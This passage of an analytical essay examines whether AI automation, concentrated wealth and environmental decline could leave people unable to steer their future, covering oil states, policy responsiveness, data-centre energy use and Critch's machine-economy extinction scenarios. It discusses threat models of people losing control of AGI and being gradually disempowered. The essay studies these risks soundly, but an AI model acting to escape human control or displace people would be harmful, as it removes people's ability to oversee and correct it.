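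The timing supports the argument from need better than the simple correlation does. Oil made no visible difference to democracy while foreign companies kept the profits, and the gap between oil producers and other countries appeared once governments had the money. But other things also changed around 1980. Many of the countries that became democratic in the following two decades were in Latin America and eastern Europe, where debt crises and the end of the Cold War played a part. Comparing oil producers with other countries can't fully separate these causes from the effect of oil money.

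Oil income doesn't determine how a government treats its people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had slightly over $8,000 a year in resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and a small circle around the president kept the money.

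Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats that rulers believe they face. Oman's sultan took power during an armed rebellion and had good reason to win people over. If that explanation is right, the prospect of revolt can protect citizens even when their taxes don't matter, and automated surveillance and policing would weaken that protection too. But Omanis gained health and schooling without gaining the power to replace their ruler, which is the combination of welfare without control that relative disempowerment describes.

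### Why Norway matters

Most of the oil research is about whether dictatorships become democracies. The worry about AI in rich countries is that democracies would decay, so the useful cases are countries that were democratic before they had oil money.

Norway is the best-known example. It had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with capable officials, little corruption and an active press, when it found oil in the 1960s. It has since built up a fund worth over $300,000 per citizen. Norway may have been lucky, but Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

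Venezuela is a partial exception. It became a democracy in 1958, nationalised its oil in 1976, and stayed democratic for more than two decades until elected presidents dismantled its institutions. Being democratic first seems to help, but it doesn't guarantee that democracy will last.

Norway is also a weaker test than it looks, because its state still needs its citizens. It collects 45% of its tax revenue from personal income tax and social security contributions, close to the OECD average, and people staff its ministries, courts and army. Norway's experience shows that a democracy can handle a windfall well, but not what would happen if the state no longer needed taxpayers, clerks and soldiers.

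### Does money already buy policy?

Governments might also listen to owners more as owners grow richer. In 2014, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared survey answers on 1,779 proposed US policy changes from 1981 to 2002 with what the government did within four years. They looked at the views of middle-income people, affluent people (those richer than 90% of the population) and organised interest groups. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that one in five affluent people supported, and about 45% of those that four in five supported. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of the affluent and the interest groups, the views of middle-income people had almost no separate effect.

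Critics replied that the two income groups rarely want different things. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the same data and found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and middle-income people 47%. Peter Enns argued that middle-income people would therefore get most of what they want even from a government that followed only the affluent.

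These findings are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests. Counting majorities treats a narrow disagreement, 51% against 49%, like a wide one, so it can hide the influence of strong support among the affluent. But when two groups' opinions move together this closely, a statistical model has few cases from which to separate their influence. Mads Elkjær and Michael Klitgaard later reviewed more than a thousand estimates from 25 studies. Most estimates suggested that governments respond more to the better-off, but the size of the gap depended heavily on how researchers had set up their models.

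None of this research deals with the kind of inequality that full automation might bring. Americans at the 90th percentile are mostly well-paid employees, such as engineers and managers, who depend on wages as middle-income people do. That may partly explain why the two groups agree so often. If most people lived on benefits funded by taxing a few owners of machines, they would probably disagree with those owners about the tax rate, and the government's choice would matter far more than it did on most of the 185 disputed proposals.

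Drago and Laine doubt that voters would win such a dispute. They cite the historian Walter Scheidel, who concluded that large falls in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse and plague, and almost never from peaceful political choice. Western Europe's welfare states are a partial counterexample because elected parliaments created them, although many of the biggest reforms followed the Second World War.

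### Rights that don't depend on work

Retired people no longer work, yet they vote in large numbers, and few governments dare to cut their pensions. Children and many disabled people also have legal protections that they didn't earn by being useful to the state. These groups would have very little political influence if it came mainly from economic need.

A defender of the argument can reply that pensioners have always lived among voters whose work was needed. Workers have parents and children, and they expect to grow old themselves, so a government that abolished pensions would face the anger of people who could still strike. Pensioners also pay tax, and in Italy almost 30% of personal income tax comes from pensions and social benefits. But withholding that tax would put little pressure on the government, because much of it is money the state paid out.

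The reply shows how pensioners' influence could depend on workers, but does not establish that it does. Pensioners may have influence simply because they vote. If so, citizens could keep their influence in the same way even if they had all stopped working.

Institutions also tend to outlast the conditions that created them. Britain kept widening the right to vote long after its kings had stopped asking Parliament for money to fight their wars, and courts enforce constitutions whose authors died centuries ago. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that institutions last partly because the people inside them can refuse to break the rules, and that governments will be tempted to replace those people with software. If rulers can control software officials, those officials won't take bribes, but they also won't build independent power bases or object on grounds of conscience.

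The same technology could also restrain a ruler. Drago and Laine note that an automated army's permissions could be written into code, which might bind the army more tightly than social norms bind soldiers. But they also expect fewer people to control such an army, and they don't know whether coups would become easier or harder overall. Much would depend on who wrote the permissions and whether a court or parliament could check them before a crisis.

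Moral beliefs matter too. Campaigners against slavery and for women's votes appealed to moral equality, and many won over people who had nothing to gain financially. If machines made the economy several times larger, a government could also honour those beliefs at little cost. It might still pay for its citizens' schooling, even if it gained nothing from it, if that took 1% of the budget. This is a serious objection to the forecast that public services would collapse, but it is less reassuring about control, because a government that provides services out of generosity can also stop providing them.

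Governments in the small Gulf monarchies come closest to not needing their citizens. In Qatar, citizens make up roughly a tenth of the population, foreign workers do most of the labour, and gas revenue funds the state. Qataris are among the richest people in the world and have little say over who governs them. Kuwaitis had more say, through an elected parliament that could question ministers, until the emir dissolved it in 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution. These countries show that rich citizens whom the state doesn't need can live under a monarchy, but because both ruling families held power before the oil money came, they don't show that a democracy would become a monarchy under the same conditions.

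## How much does automation add to environmental damage today?

The next step in the argument is that environmental damage would go uncorrected if the public lost its leverage over firms and governments. Most of today's damage began when firms and governments still needed people's work and used little AI. Computers now add to it by using electricity, water and materials. This direct footprint is small worldwide but can be large for a particular town. How people use computers may matter far more, and could raise or lower the total damage.

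### Damage that began before AI

Scientists often summarise the planet's condition with nine planetary boundaries, which are limits on pressures such as greenhouse gases, fertiliser and land clearing. Within these limits, conditions should stay close to those of the past 11,700 years, when people developed farming and cities. The Planetary Health Check (2026), an annual assessment by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, finds that people have crossed seven of the nine.

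Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (2026) lists four of the seven as high-risk: climate change, the loss of living nature, nutrient pollution, and synthetic substances such as plastics and pesticides. Land clearing, freshwater disruption and ocean acidification exceed their limits by a smaller margin. The ozone layer and the amount of dust and soot in the air are still within their limits, though South Asia exceeds a regional limit for dust and soot.

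Fanning and Raworth (2025), in *Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries monitors a world out of balance*, compared conditions at the start of the century with those about two decades later:

| Pressure | Limit | 2000–2001 | 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO2 in the atmosphere (parts per million) | 350 | 370 | 416 |
| Nitrogen fertiliser (million tonnes a year) | 62 | 134 | 193 |
| Phosphorus fertiliser (million tonnes a year) | 6.2 | 14 | 23 |
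| Hazardous chemicals produced (million tonnes a year) | 60 | 933 | 1,964 |
| Land with abnormal soil moisture | 11.1% | 15.9% | 19.3% |
| Forest remaining (million square km) | at least 48 | 39 | 38 |

All six pressures were already past their limits in 2000. Even the later figures date from before generative AI came into wide use, so it can explain almost none of the overshoot. The science-communication group Globaia dates the breach of the limit for living nature to the late 1800s. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check 2025* lists the main causes as fossil fuels, deforestation, unsustainable farming and the overuse of fresh water.

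Older software probably played some part, since firms used computers to find oil and plan deliveries long before 2022, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of industry. The limits also involve judgement. Crossing one means that risks are rising, but it doesn't show when, or whether, something will collapse.

CO2 emissions from fossil fuels have also built up over decades, from about 9 billion tonnes in 1960 to around 38 billion today, according to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026). The Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a 0.4% fall this year, partly because the war in Iran has reduced oil use, but the uncertainty ranges from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. Total CO2 emissions, which include deforestation and peat fires, should still rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes.

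### How much electricity AI uses

Data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 415 billion kilowatt-hours, of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's total, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives a figure of 485 TWh for 2025 and a central projection of 950 TWh for 2030, about 3% of world demand.

These figures cover all kinds of data centres, including those that stream films, store photographs and process bank payments. They also cover much of the ordinary software that trades shares or sets prices. AI accounts for only part of the total, and the IEA's growth rates give a rough idea of its share.

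In 2025, electricity use grew by 50% in AI-focused data centres and by 17% in data centres overall. If use in the other data centres did not change, AI-focused centres must have made up 34% of the total in 2024, because 50% growth in that share adds 17% to the total. They would then have used about 212 TWh in 2025, or 44% of the total. If use in the other centres grew by 10% instead, AI-focused centres used about 109 TWh, or 22%.

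Either figure is less than 1% of the world's electricity. The calculation is approximate because AI-focused centres can run other software and ordinary data centres also run some AI.

AI's share of growth in electricity demand is larger than its share of use, but still modest worldwide. Data centres of all kinds used 70 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that total demand grew by 3%. That is roughly 830 TWh, so data centres accounted for about 8% of the increase. Industry, household appliances and commercial buildings remained the main causes, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026). IIR's *World Energy Outlook 2025*, a refrigeration institute's summary of the IEA's long-term scenarios, also attributes less than 10% of global growth to data centres and AI.

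The 2030 projection could be too high or too low. Shortages of memory chips, gas turbines and grid connections are slowing construction, and a fall in investors' confidence would slow it further. But if suppliers resolve these shortages and energy-intensive uses such as video generation spread quickly, the IEA thinks demand after 2030 could exceed its central projection.

### Carbon, water and materials

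The IEA expects data-centre emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, which implies about 175 million tonnes today. That is less than 0.5% of the world's fossil CO2. If AI-focused centres use the same mix of power sources as the rest, they produce between 0.1% and 0.2% of the world total. Making the chips and constructing the buildings adds more emissions.

*Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that emissions from electricity generation fell by 0.9% in 2025, even though data centres used much more power that year. Emissions might have fallen further without the extra demand, because a wind farm that supplies a new data centre can't also replace a coal plant.

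Data centres also use little water on a world scale. In 2025, the agency estimated that they consume about 560 billion litres a year, including the water used by the power stations that supply them. That equals roughly 0.01% of the around 4 trillion cubic metres of fresh water that people withdraw each year, mostly for farming. Operators can reduce their water use, but this sometimes takes more electricity, because cooling servers by evaporating water often uses less electricity than running chillers.

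Data centres also account for only a small share of demand for most minerals. The agency projected that in 2030 they would need the equivalent of about 2% of today's global copper use, but 11% of today's use of gallium, a metal used in power electronics. Gallium supplies depend heavily on China, so the main concern with gallium is security of supply.

Peng Wang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that generative AI could produce between 1.2 and 5 million tonnes of electronic waste in total from 2020 to 2030. The world discarded about 62 million tonnes of electronics in 2022 alone. The range is wide because the amount depends on how fast companies buy servers and how soon they replace them. Using servers longer, or reusing their parts, would reduce the waste considerably.

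### Why the local burden can be heavy

World averages understate the effect data centres can have on the places where they are built. Data centres used about 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. In the United States, they accounted for around half of the growth in electricity use in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Local demand on this scale can require new wells, even if data centres account for only 0.01% of water use worldwide.

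Many American data centre developers don't want to wait years for a grid connection, so they plan to burn natural gas on site. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of onsite gas power could supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Developers have started clearing land or building at about a fifth of the projects. A site without a grid connection needs spare turbines in case one fails, and the IEA calculates that developers must install 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre needs.

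The gas turbines' effect on the climate depends on how much power they deliver. If they supplied 10 gigawatts on average, they would generate about 88 million megawatt-hours a year. At 0.4 to 0.5 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, they would emit 35 to 44 million tonnes a year, or 20% to 25% of what all data centres emit today. They would also emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and pollute the air that people nearby breathe.

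A gas plant can run for decades, so one built in a hurry could keep polluting long after the grid can meet demand without it. It could also become a backup that rarely runs. Few of these plants exist yet, and how often they run will depend largely on the price of gas and what local regulators require.

### Using AI to cut emissions, and to raise them

AI can also save energy. For example, Google reported in 2016 that a system from its AI laboratory DeepMind had cut the energy used for cooling in its data centres by up to 40%. The reduction in the data centres' total electricity use was much smaller, because servers use most of the power.

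The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3% of the energy that consumers and firms use. This equals about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times the electricity that the agency expects data centres to use in 2030. The comparison is loose because some of the savings would be in fuel rather than electricity. The agency says these savings depend on energy users overcoming barriers to adoption. Energy companies told the agency that their biggest barrier is a lack of digital skills. Many also lack usable data or have equipment that isn't connected to anything.

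The economist Nicholas Stern and co-authors estimated in *Green and intelligent* (2025) that AI could cut yearly greenhouse gas emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes by 2035. This is 9 to 15 times what the IEA expects data centres to emit that year, and more than their own higher estimate of AI's emissions.

Stern and colleagues studied electricity, meat and dairy, and passenger vehicles, which together produce nearly half of the world's emissions. New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up. The researchers assumed that AI would make cleaner products better or cheaper, so that each would go through these stages sooner. They compared the resulting emissions with those in a future where the products spread at their expected pace.

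The weak point is that the size of the acceleration is assumed. If AI helps chemists design a better meat substitute, people still have to want to eat it, and if solar power spreads quickly, it is hard to say how much AI contributed. The total also leaves out any emissions AI adds elsewhere. Stern and co-authors don't expect markets to deliver the cuts unaided, and call on governments to direct AI towards them. Their result therefore depends on public control, which could weaken if the wider argument is right.

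Oil companies use the same kinds of tools. In 2019, Microsoft said that its cloud and data technology could help ExxonMobil raise output in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico by up to 50,000 barrels a day by 2025. Burning that much oil would emit about 8 million tonnes of CO2 a year. The net effect on the climate would be smaller, because the extra oil would lower prices slightly and lead other companies to pump less. Microsoft's figure was also a hopeful forecast in a sales announcement, not a measured result.

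AI could also raise emissions by making people richer. The IEA estimates that faster growth from AI could increase world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. That is close to the 3% that AI might save, so the two effects could roughly cancel out. The agency expects energy policy and energy technology to matter much more than either.

Convenience can have the same effect without anyone getting richer. Mustapha Harb and colleagues (2018) gave 13 people in the San Francisco area a free chauffeur for a week to simulate having a self-driving car. The distance their cars travelled rose by 83%, and some of the increase came from errands without the owner on board. The sample is too small for a forecast, and a free week encourages extra use. But an estimate based only on how efficiently self-driving cars brake and accelerate would leave out this additional travel.

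### When efficiency leads to more energy use

The chauffeur experiment shows how people use more of something when it becomes easier. People can also use more of a resource when greater efficiency makes it cheaper to use, which economists call the rebound effect. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons described an extreme case, arguing that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

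The result depends on the price elasticity of demand, written e, which measures how strongly people respond to prices. If e is 0.5, a 1% fall in price raises use by about 0.5%. Now suppose that a service becomes twice as energy-efficient and its price halves. Each use takes half the energy, but people use the service 2^e times as much, so:

new energy use ÷ old energy use = ½ × 2^e = 2^(e − 1)

| Elasticity e | Use of the service | Energy use |
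|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Falls 50% |
| 0.5 | Rises 41% | Falls 29% |
| 1 | Doubles | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | Rises 183% | Rises 41% |

Greater efficiency increases total energy use when e is above 1. This assumes that the price falls by the same percentage as the energy needed per unit, which is realistic only if energy makes up nearly the whole cost. If energy is a fifth of the cost, halving it lowers the price by only 10%. With e at 1.5, the number of units used then rises by 17%, but total energy use still falls by 41%. Efficiency gains are therefore more likely to increase energy use when they come with other savings, such as cheaper chips.

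The IEA says that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, the number of tasks would have had to grow at least 15-fold. If the price per task fell tenfold, that growth implies a price elasticity of demand of about 1.2, just high enough for efficiency gains to increase energy use.

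That estimate shouldn't be taken too seriously, because rebound is only one of several things that affected electricity use. AI models also became more capable in 2025, so people would have used them more even at the old price. The mix of tasks changed too. Generating a video, or having an AI agent work through a long job, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

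Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) argue in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* that debates about AI and the environment pay too little attention to rebound effects. They draw on research from several fields to describe how savings from efficiency can disappear. Cheaper AI can lead people to use more of it, and a firm that saves money with AI can spend it on something that pollutes. AI can also change habits and whole industries, for example when faster deliveries encourage more shopping. The paper is a good reason to distrust forecasts that count only the savings, but it doesn't measure the size of these effects, so it can't show that they outweigh the savings.

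More computing doesn't always require much more electricity. Eric Masanet and colleagues (2020) estimated that the computing work done in data centres grew more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only about 6%. Companies had moved their software from half-idle machines in back offices to large, efficient centres. They could make that move only once, and data-centre electricity use has grown by about 12% a year since 2017, according to the IEA.

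### Can economies grow while emissions fall?

Efficiency does not always lead to more consumption, since some countries' economies grow while their emissions fall. Economists call this decoupling. It is relative when output grows faster than environmental damage and absolute when output grows while damage falls.

CSIRO reports that 40 economies significantly reduced their fossil CO2 emissions while growing between 2016 and 2025, up from 22 in the previous decade. These 40 produce only 26% of the world's fossil CO2 emissions. The world as a whole has achieved only relative decoupling, meaning that emissions are still rising but more slowly than the economy. Total CO2 emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before, while the world economy grew several times faster.

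A country's emissions can fall because it imports goods that it used to make. To account for this, Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel's 2023 study counted the emissions from everything that people in rich countries consumed, including imports. In 11 of the 36 countries studied, these emissions still fell between 2013 and 2019 while the economy grew, so trade does not explain all of the reductions. But at the pace of those years, the 11 countries would take more than 220 years on average to cut their emissions by 95%.

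That is far too slow for the targets governments have set. To keep a small chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, the world would have to cut greenhouse gas emissions by nearly half between 2019 and 2030, according to Financial Express' *Global CO2 emissions to drop 0.4% this year* (2026), but it is currently projected to cut them by 2% at best. The United Nations said in September that the world would miss the 1.5°C target within years, according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026). CSIRO puts the remaining budget for the less demanding 2°C limit at 1,035 billion tonnes of CO2, or 24 years of emissions at today's rate.

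Falling carbon emissions are also weak evidence that damage from fertiliser, chemicals or forest loss is falling. Fanning and Raworth found that the typical ecological indicator rose from 75% past its limit in 2000 to 96% in 2022. The damage grew more slowly than world output, which more than doubled over the same period.

Faster economic growth makes absolute decoupling harder. Halving emissions in ten years means cutting them by 6.7% a year. The European Union's emissions are expected to fall by 1.5% in 2026, and at that rate halving them would take 46 years. If an economy grows by 2% a year, halving its emissions in a decade requires cutting emissions per unit of output by 8.5% a year. Jones thinks AI could eventually push US growth above 5% a year, and at 5% the cut would have to be 11% a year.

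## Would a machine-run economy keep the planet fit for people?

So far, economic growth has come from industries that hire people and sell to them. Andrew Critch, who wrote the production web stories, thinks the greatest danger will come when industry no longer needs people as workers or customers. In a 2024 post, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he argues that self-sustaining automated industries could drive humanity to extinction through pollution, resource depletion or war. A separate argument is that machines could outbid people for land and energy even without pollution.

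### Industry without workers or customers

Critch divides industry into a "machine economy" and a "human economy". The machine economy builds and maintains machines, and includes mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The human economy serves people but not machines, and includes health care, farming, education, entertainment and environmental stewardship. He expects the machine economy to flourish and the human economy to languish. Only people want a river restored for swimming, so spending on such work could shrink along with people's share of income.

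This could happen even if every AI system obeyed its owner. Critch expects 1% to 10% of people to tolerate the change and gain power from it, until machines replace them too. Some would put their own goals first, some would think only about the short term, and some would welcome machines as humanity's successors. He bases this partly on his personal impression, from talking to hundreds of colleagues in AI, that perhaps 10% of them would accept human extinction for the sake of other goals.

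Critch gives humanity a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI. He puts a 35% chance on extinction after people lose control of one of the first AGI systems, and another 50% on extinction by the gradual route. He thinks the decisive period for the gradual route will most likely be 2030 to 2040, with the last people dying by 2050. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, he explains that the 35% and the 50% don't overlap. His estimates therefore imply that if humanity survives the first danger, which he thinks has a 65% chance, there is a 77% chance (50/65) that the gradual route kills everyone.

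The argument has three premises: industry can sustain itself without people, machines can tolerate conditions that people cannot, and nobody with power enforces limits. If these were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 92% to give 77% overall. They are probably linked, so the calculation is only a rough guide to how confident Critch must be. His post gives reasons to take them seriously but little evidence for that much confidence.

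No group of factories can sustain itself today. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* describes researcher Damon Binder's estimate of how fast a self-replicating economy could grow if labour were free. He used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and found that such an economy could double in size roughly every year, even under heavy regulation. The estimate assumes that machines can do all the work, so it isn't evidence that they will.

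*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. Environmental damage could interrupt that progress. Until machines became self-sufficient, they would stop running if a drought or a food riot kept people from working.

If Binder's growth rate is right, owners would also have less reason to prevent slow damage. An investor who can double her money every year would pay less than $1 million today to avoid a $1 billion loss in ten years, because $1 million doubled ten times is $1.02 billion.

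*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* lists farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen as things people need and machines don't. Oxygen is the least convincing example, since burning all known fossil fuel reserves would use up less than 3% of it. Rivers and farmland are much easier to ruin. Machines also have needs, such as very pure water for making chips and cool conditions for running them, but a chip factory can purify the water it takes from a river without cleaning up the river.

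**Would anyone enforce limits?** This premise matters most, because industry's need for people has never protected the environment by itself. A factory's smoke mostly harms people who work elsewhere, so the factory can pollute without losing its workers. London's employers needed workers in December 1952, but smog, mainly from coal fires, still killed at least 4,000 people that month. The air improved after Parliament passed the Clean Air Act in 1956.

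In one version of the production web, governments cannot shut the companies down without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. A commenter on Critch's post replied that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction. The commenter thought it would be harder to agree that the danger was real and on what to do about it, and that AI could help with both. This is a good objection to the forecast of extinction, but it is less reassuring about smaller harms, since air pollution already contributes to millions of deaths a year and governments still tolerate much of it.

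### How machines could outbid people for land

A small example shows how prices alone could lead to what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment.

Suppose 300 people live in a valley with 100 hectares of farmland. Each hectare feeds four people, so they farm 75 hectares and leave the rest idle. Growing food costs $1,000 a hectare each year, or $250 per person. Each person can spend at most $1,000 a year on food, and nobody can import any. An automated firm then offers to rent all the land for solar panels and servers, and farmers have to match its offer to keep farming.

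| Firm's yearly offer per hectare | Yearly cost of one person's food |
|---|---|
| $0 | $250 |
| $1,000 | $500 |
| $3,000 | $1,000 |
| $7,000 | $2,000 |

If the firm offers more than $3,000, it gets the land for its machines, and people can no longer afford enough food. This could take just over three years if the firm starts by offering $1,000 and better chips let it double its offer every two years. Total income in the valley still goes up, nobody has broken a law, and the soil may be in perfect condition.

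The result depends on who owns the land. A woman who owns a quarter of a hectare, enough to feed herself, is safe. When the rent reaches $7,000 a hectare, her food costs $1,750 a year more than at the start, but she could rent out her plot for the same amount. She loses that protection if she sells too early. If she sold when the rent was $1,000 a hectare, for 20 times the yearly rent, she would get $5,000, which pays only $250 a year at 5% interest.

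A government could stop people from selling the land they need, or it could tax the rent and share it out. At $7,000 a hectare, the rent comes to $700,000 a year, or $2,333 for each person, which is more than enough for food. Land is good to tax because owners can't move it abroad or produce less of it. But sharing out the money still requires a government that cares what happens to people without land.

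High food prices have caused starvation before. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed 2 to 3 million people, happened mainly because wartime spending pushed food prices beyond what rural labourers could pay. Some historians dispute this because they think the harvest was worse than Sen believed.

Kulveit and colleagues expect prices to diverge. Products that mostly take thinking to make, such as entertainment in virtual worlds, could become very cheap, while goods that need a lot of land or energy become expensive. Average prices could then look reassuring even as housing and food became harder to afford.

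Binder thinks scarce raw materials would not put a hard limit on growth. If he is right, machines and people would not have to compete for metals, but the supply of land would still be nearly fixed.

Land could become scarce long before sunlight did. A solar farm produces very roughly 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so meeting the world's current energy use of about 20 terawatts would take 2 million square kilometres. Ten times as much energy would take 20 million, which is more than all the world's cropland. Many of the panels could go in deserts or at sea, where they would not displace farms.

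### The waste-heat limit

Even a machine economy that emitted no carbon would warm the planet, because nearly all the energy it used would end up as heat. The warming effect of waste heat is tiny today. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put it at 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse gases people have added.

They estimate the warming by balancing the heat that reaches the surface against the heat that leaves it. A warm object radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, which gives:

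warming = 288 × [(1 + h)^(1/4) − 1]

Here 288 is the Earth's average temperature in kelvin (15°C), and h is waste heat as a share of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 TW, so waste heat would reach 1% of that when energy use reached 1,200 TW, or 60 times today's level. The time this takes depends on how fast energy use grows:

years = ln(60) / ln(1 + growth rate)

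This gives about 180 years at 2.3% a year and 16 years at 30%. The table applies the same method to three more dangerous levels of warming that Balbi and Lingam discuss.

| Warming from waste heat | Possible effect | Energy use compared with today | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7°C | Adds to existing climate change | 60 times | 180 | 16 |
| 6°C | Collapse of biodiversity | 520 times | 275 | 24 |
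| 12°C | Large areas too hot for people | 1,060 times | 306 | 27 |
| 42°C | Gradual loss of the oceans | 4,340 times | 368 | 32 |

Actual warming would probably be greater, because the formula leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds. If waste heat equalled 1% of absorbed sunlight, it would add 2.4 watts per square metre, almost as much as today's greenhouse effect from human emissions.

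The table is a calculation rather than a forecast. It assumes that energy use grows at a constant rate, that all the energy comes from sources such as nuclear power or fossil fuels, that industry uses it on Earth, and that nobody intervenes. The 2.3% rate is close to the average since 1800, but the 30% rate for an automated economy is made up. To sustain 30% growth until the 16th year, industry would have to add about 280 TW in a single year, which is 14 times what the world uses now.

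Solar power would delay the problem because most of the sunlight that falls on a panel would have warmed the ground anyway. In Balbi and Lingam's ideal case, solar power adds 30% as much heat as other sources for the same energy. That would delay each date in the table by 53 years at 2.3% growth, but by less than five years at 30%. Solar farms producing 1,200 TW would cover about four-fifths of the world's land, so people would run out of farmland first.

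*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) argues that waste heat rises in strict proportion to the scale and speed of computing. This holds for a given chip, but not as chips become more efficient.

Industry could avoid the limit by moving into space, where machines would have nearly constant sunlight and could radiate their heat away from the Earth. Balbi and Lingam point out that energy sent back to the surface would still warm it. Moving would also have to become cheaper than expanding on Earth, where the mines, factories and power lines already are. If energy use grew by 30% a year, industry would have less than two decades to move before waste heat mattered.

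### Would owners protect the planet?

The people who own the machines also need breathable air, and most of them care about their children. This gives them a strong reason to prevent a disaster that would affect everyone, such as runaway warming. They have less reason to protect a river in another country, and they can buy filtered air and cooled houses.

Even owners who would suffer from the damage might not prevent it. Suppose each of 1,000 owners can gain $10 million by using a process that does $100 million of damage, spread evenly among them all. Each owner who uses the process bears only $100,000 of the damage it causes, so all of them use it, and each ends up $90 million worse off. With only five owners, each would bear $20 million of the damage from their own process, so none would use it. Concentrated ownership could therefore help protect the environment, but only from damage that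 falls on the owners themselves.

Rich societies have often paid for cleaner surroundings. In 1995, the economists Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger found that several kinds of air and water pollution got worse as countries began to grow richer and then improved, usually before income reached $8,000 per person in 1985 dollars. If automation made the economy ten times larger, a clean-up that costs 2% of output today would cost 0.2%, as long as pollution had not grown too. But carbon dioxide has not followed this pattern as clearly. The improvements also depended partly on laws, which residents could demand because they had votes as well as money.

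### What environmental law has achieved

Governments' greatest environmental success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which has phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals it covers. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by around 2040. It helped that only a few companies made these chemicals, that they could develop substitutes, and that the treaty restricted trade with countries that didn't join. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there cracked down. The same measurements would also detect emissions from a fully automated factory.

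The United States reduced acid rain by capping sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations. From 1995, stations in the scheme needed a permit for every ton they emitted and could sell unused permits, so those that could cut emissions cheaply had a reason to cut more. Monitors in the chimneys measured the emissions. Sulphur dioxide emissions from American power stations have fallen by more than 90% since 1990, though cheap natural gas also helped by replacing coal. According to satellite data, China cut its sulphur emissions by about three-quarters in the decade after 2007, so a government can clean the air without competitive elections. But China's leaders still needed workers and had reason to fear public anger about smog.

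Automated firms might be easier to regulate if inspectors could read their instructions and records, but software can also help a company cheat. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognise an official emissions test. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during the test but not on the road. American regulators uncovered the fraud after independent researchers measured the exhaust from cars in normal use.

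Climate policy has been much less successful. Governments signed a United Nations climate convention in 1992, but yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by about two-thirds. Fossil fuels still supply around 80% of the world's energy, so restricting them affects almost every industry. Much of the benefit of cutting emissions goes to people in other countries or later generations, while the costs fall on companies and consumers now.

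Critch and Russell compare a machine-run economy to the fossil fuel industry. This comparison fits better than one with the makers of ozone-destroying chemicals, because most people would depend on a machine-run economy for basic goods. Governments could set limits most easily while automated firms were still small, but the damage would also be hardest to see then. Critch wants industries such as health care and farming to stay large and profitable, so that powerful businesses keep lobbying for what people need. When a commenter asked how people could sustain this without economic, political or military power, he replied that they couldn't, and would have to keep some economic or political power over machines to survive.

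## Do the three trends make one another worse?

Automation, concentrated wealth and environmental decline could each do harm alone. The argument that together they would leave people unable to steer their future also depends on each making the others worse. Four connections between them matter most, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### How strong are the connections?

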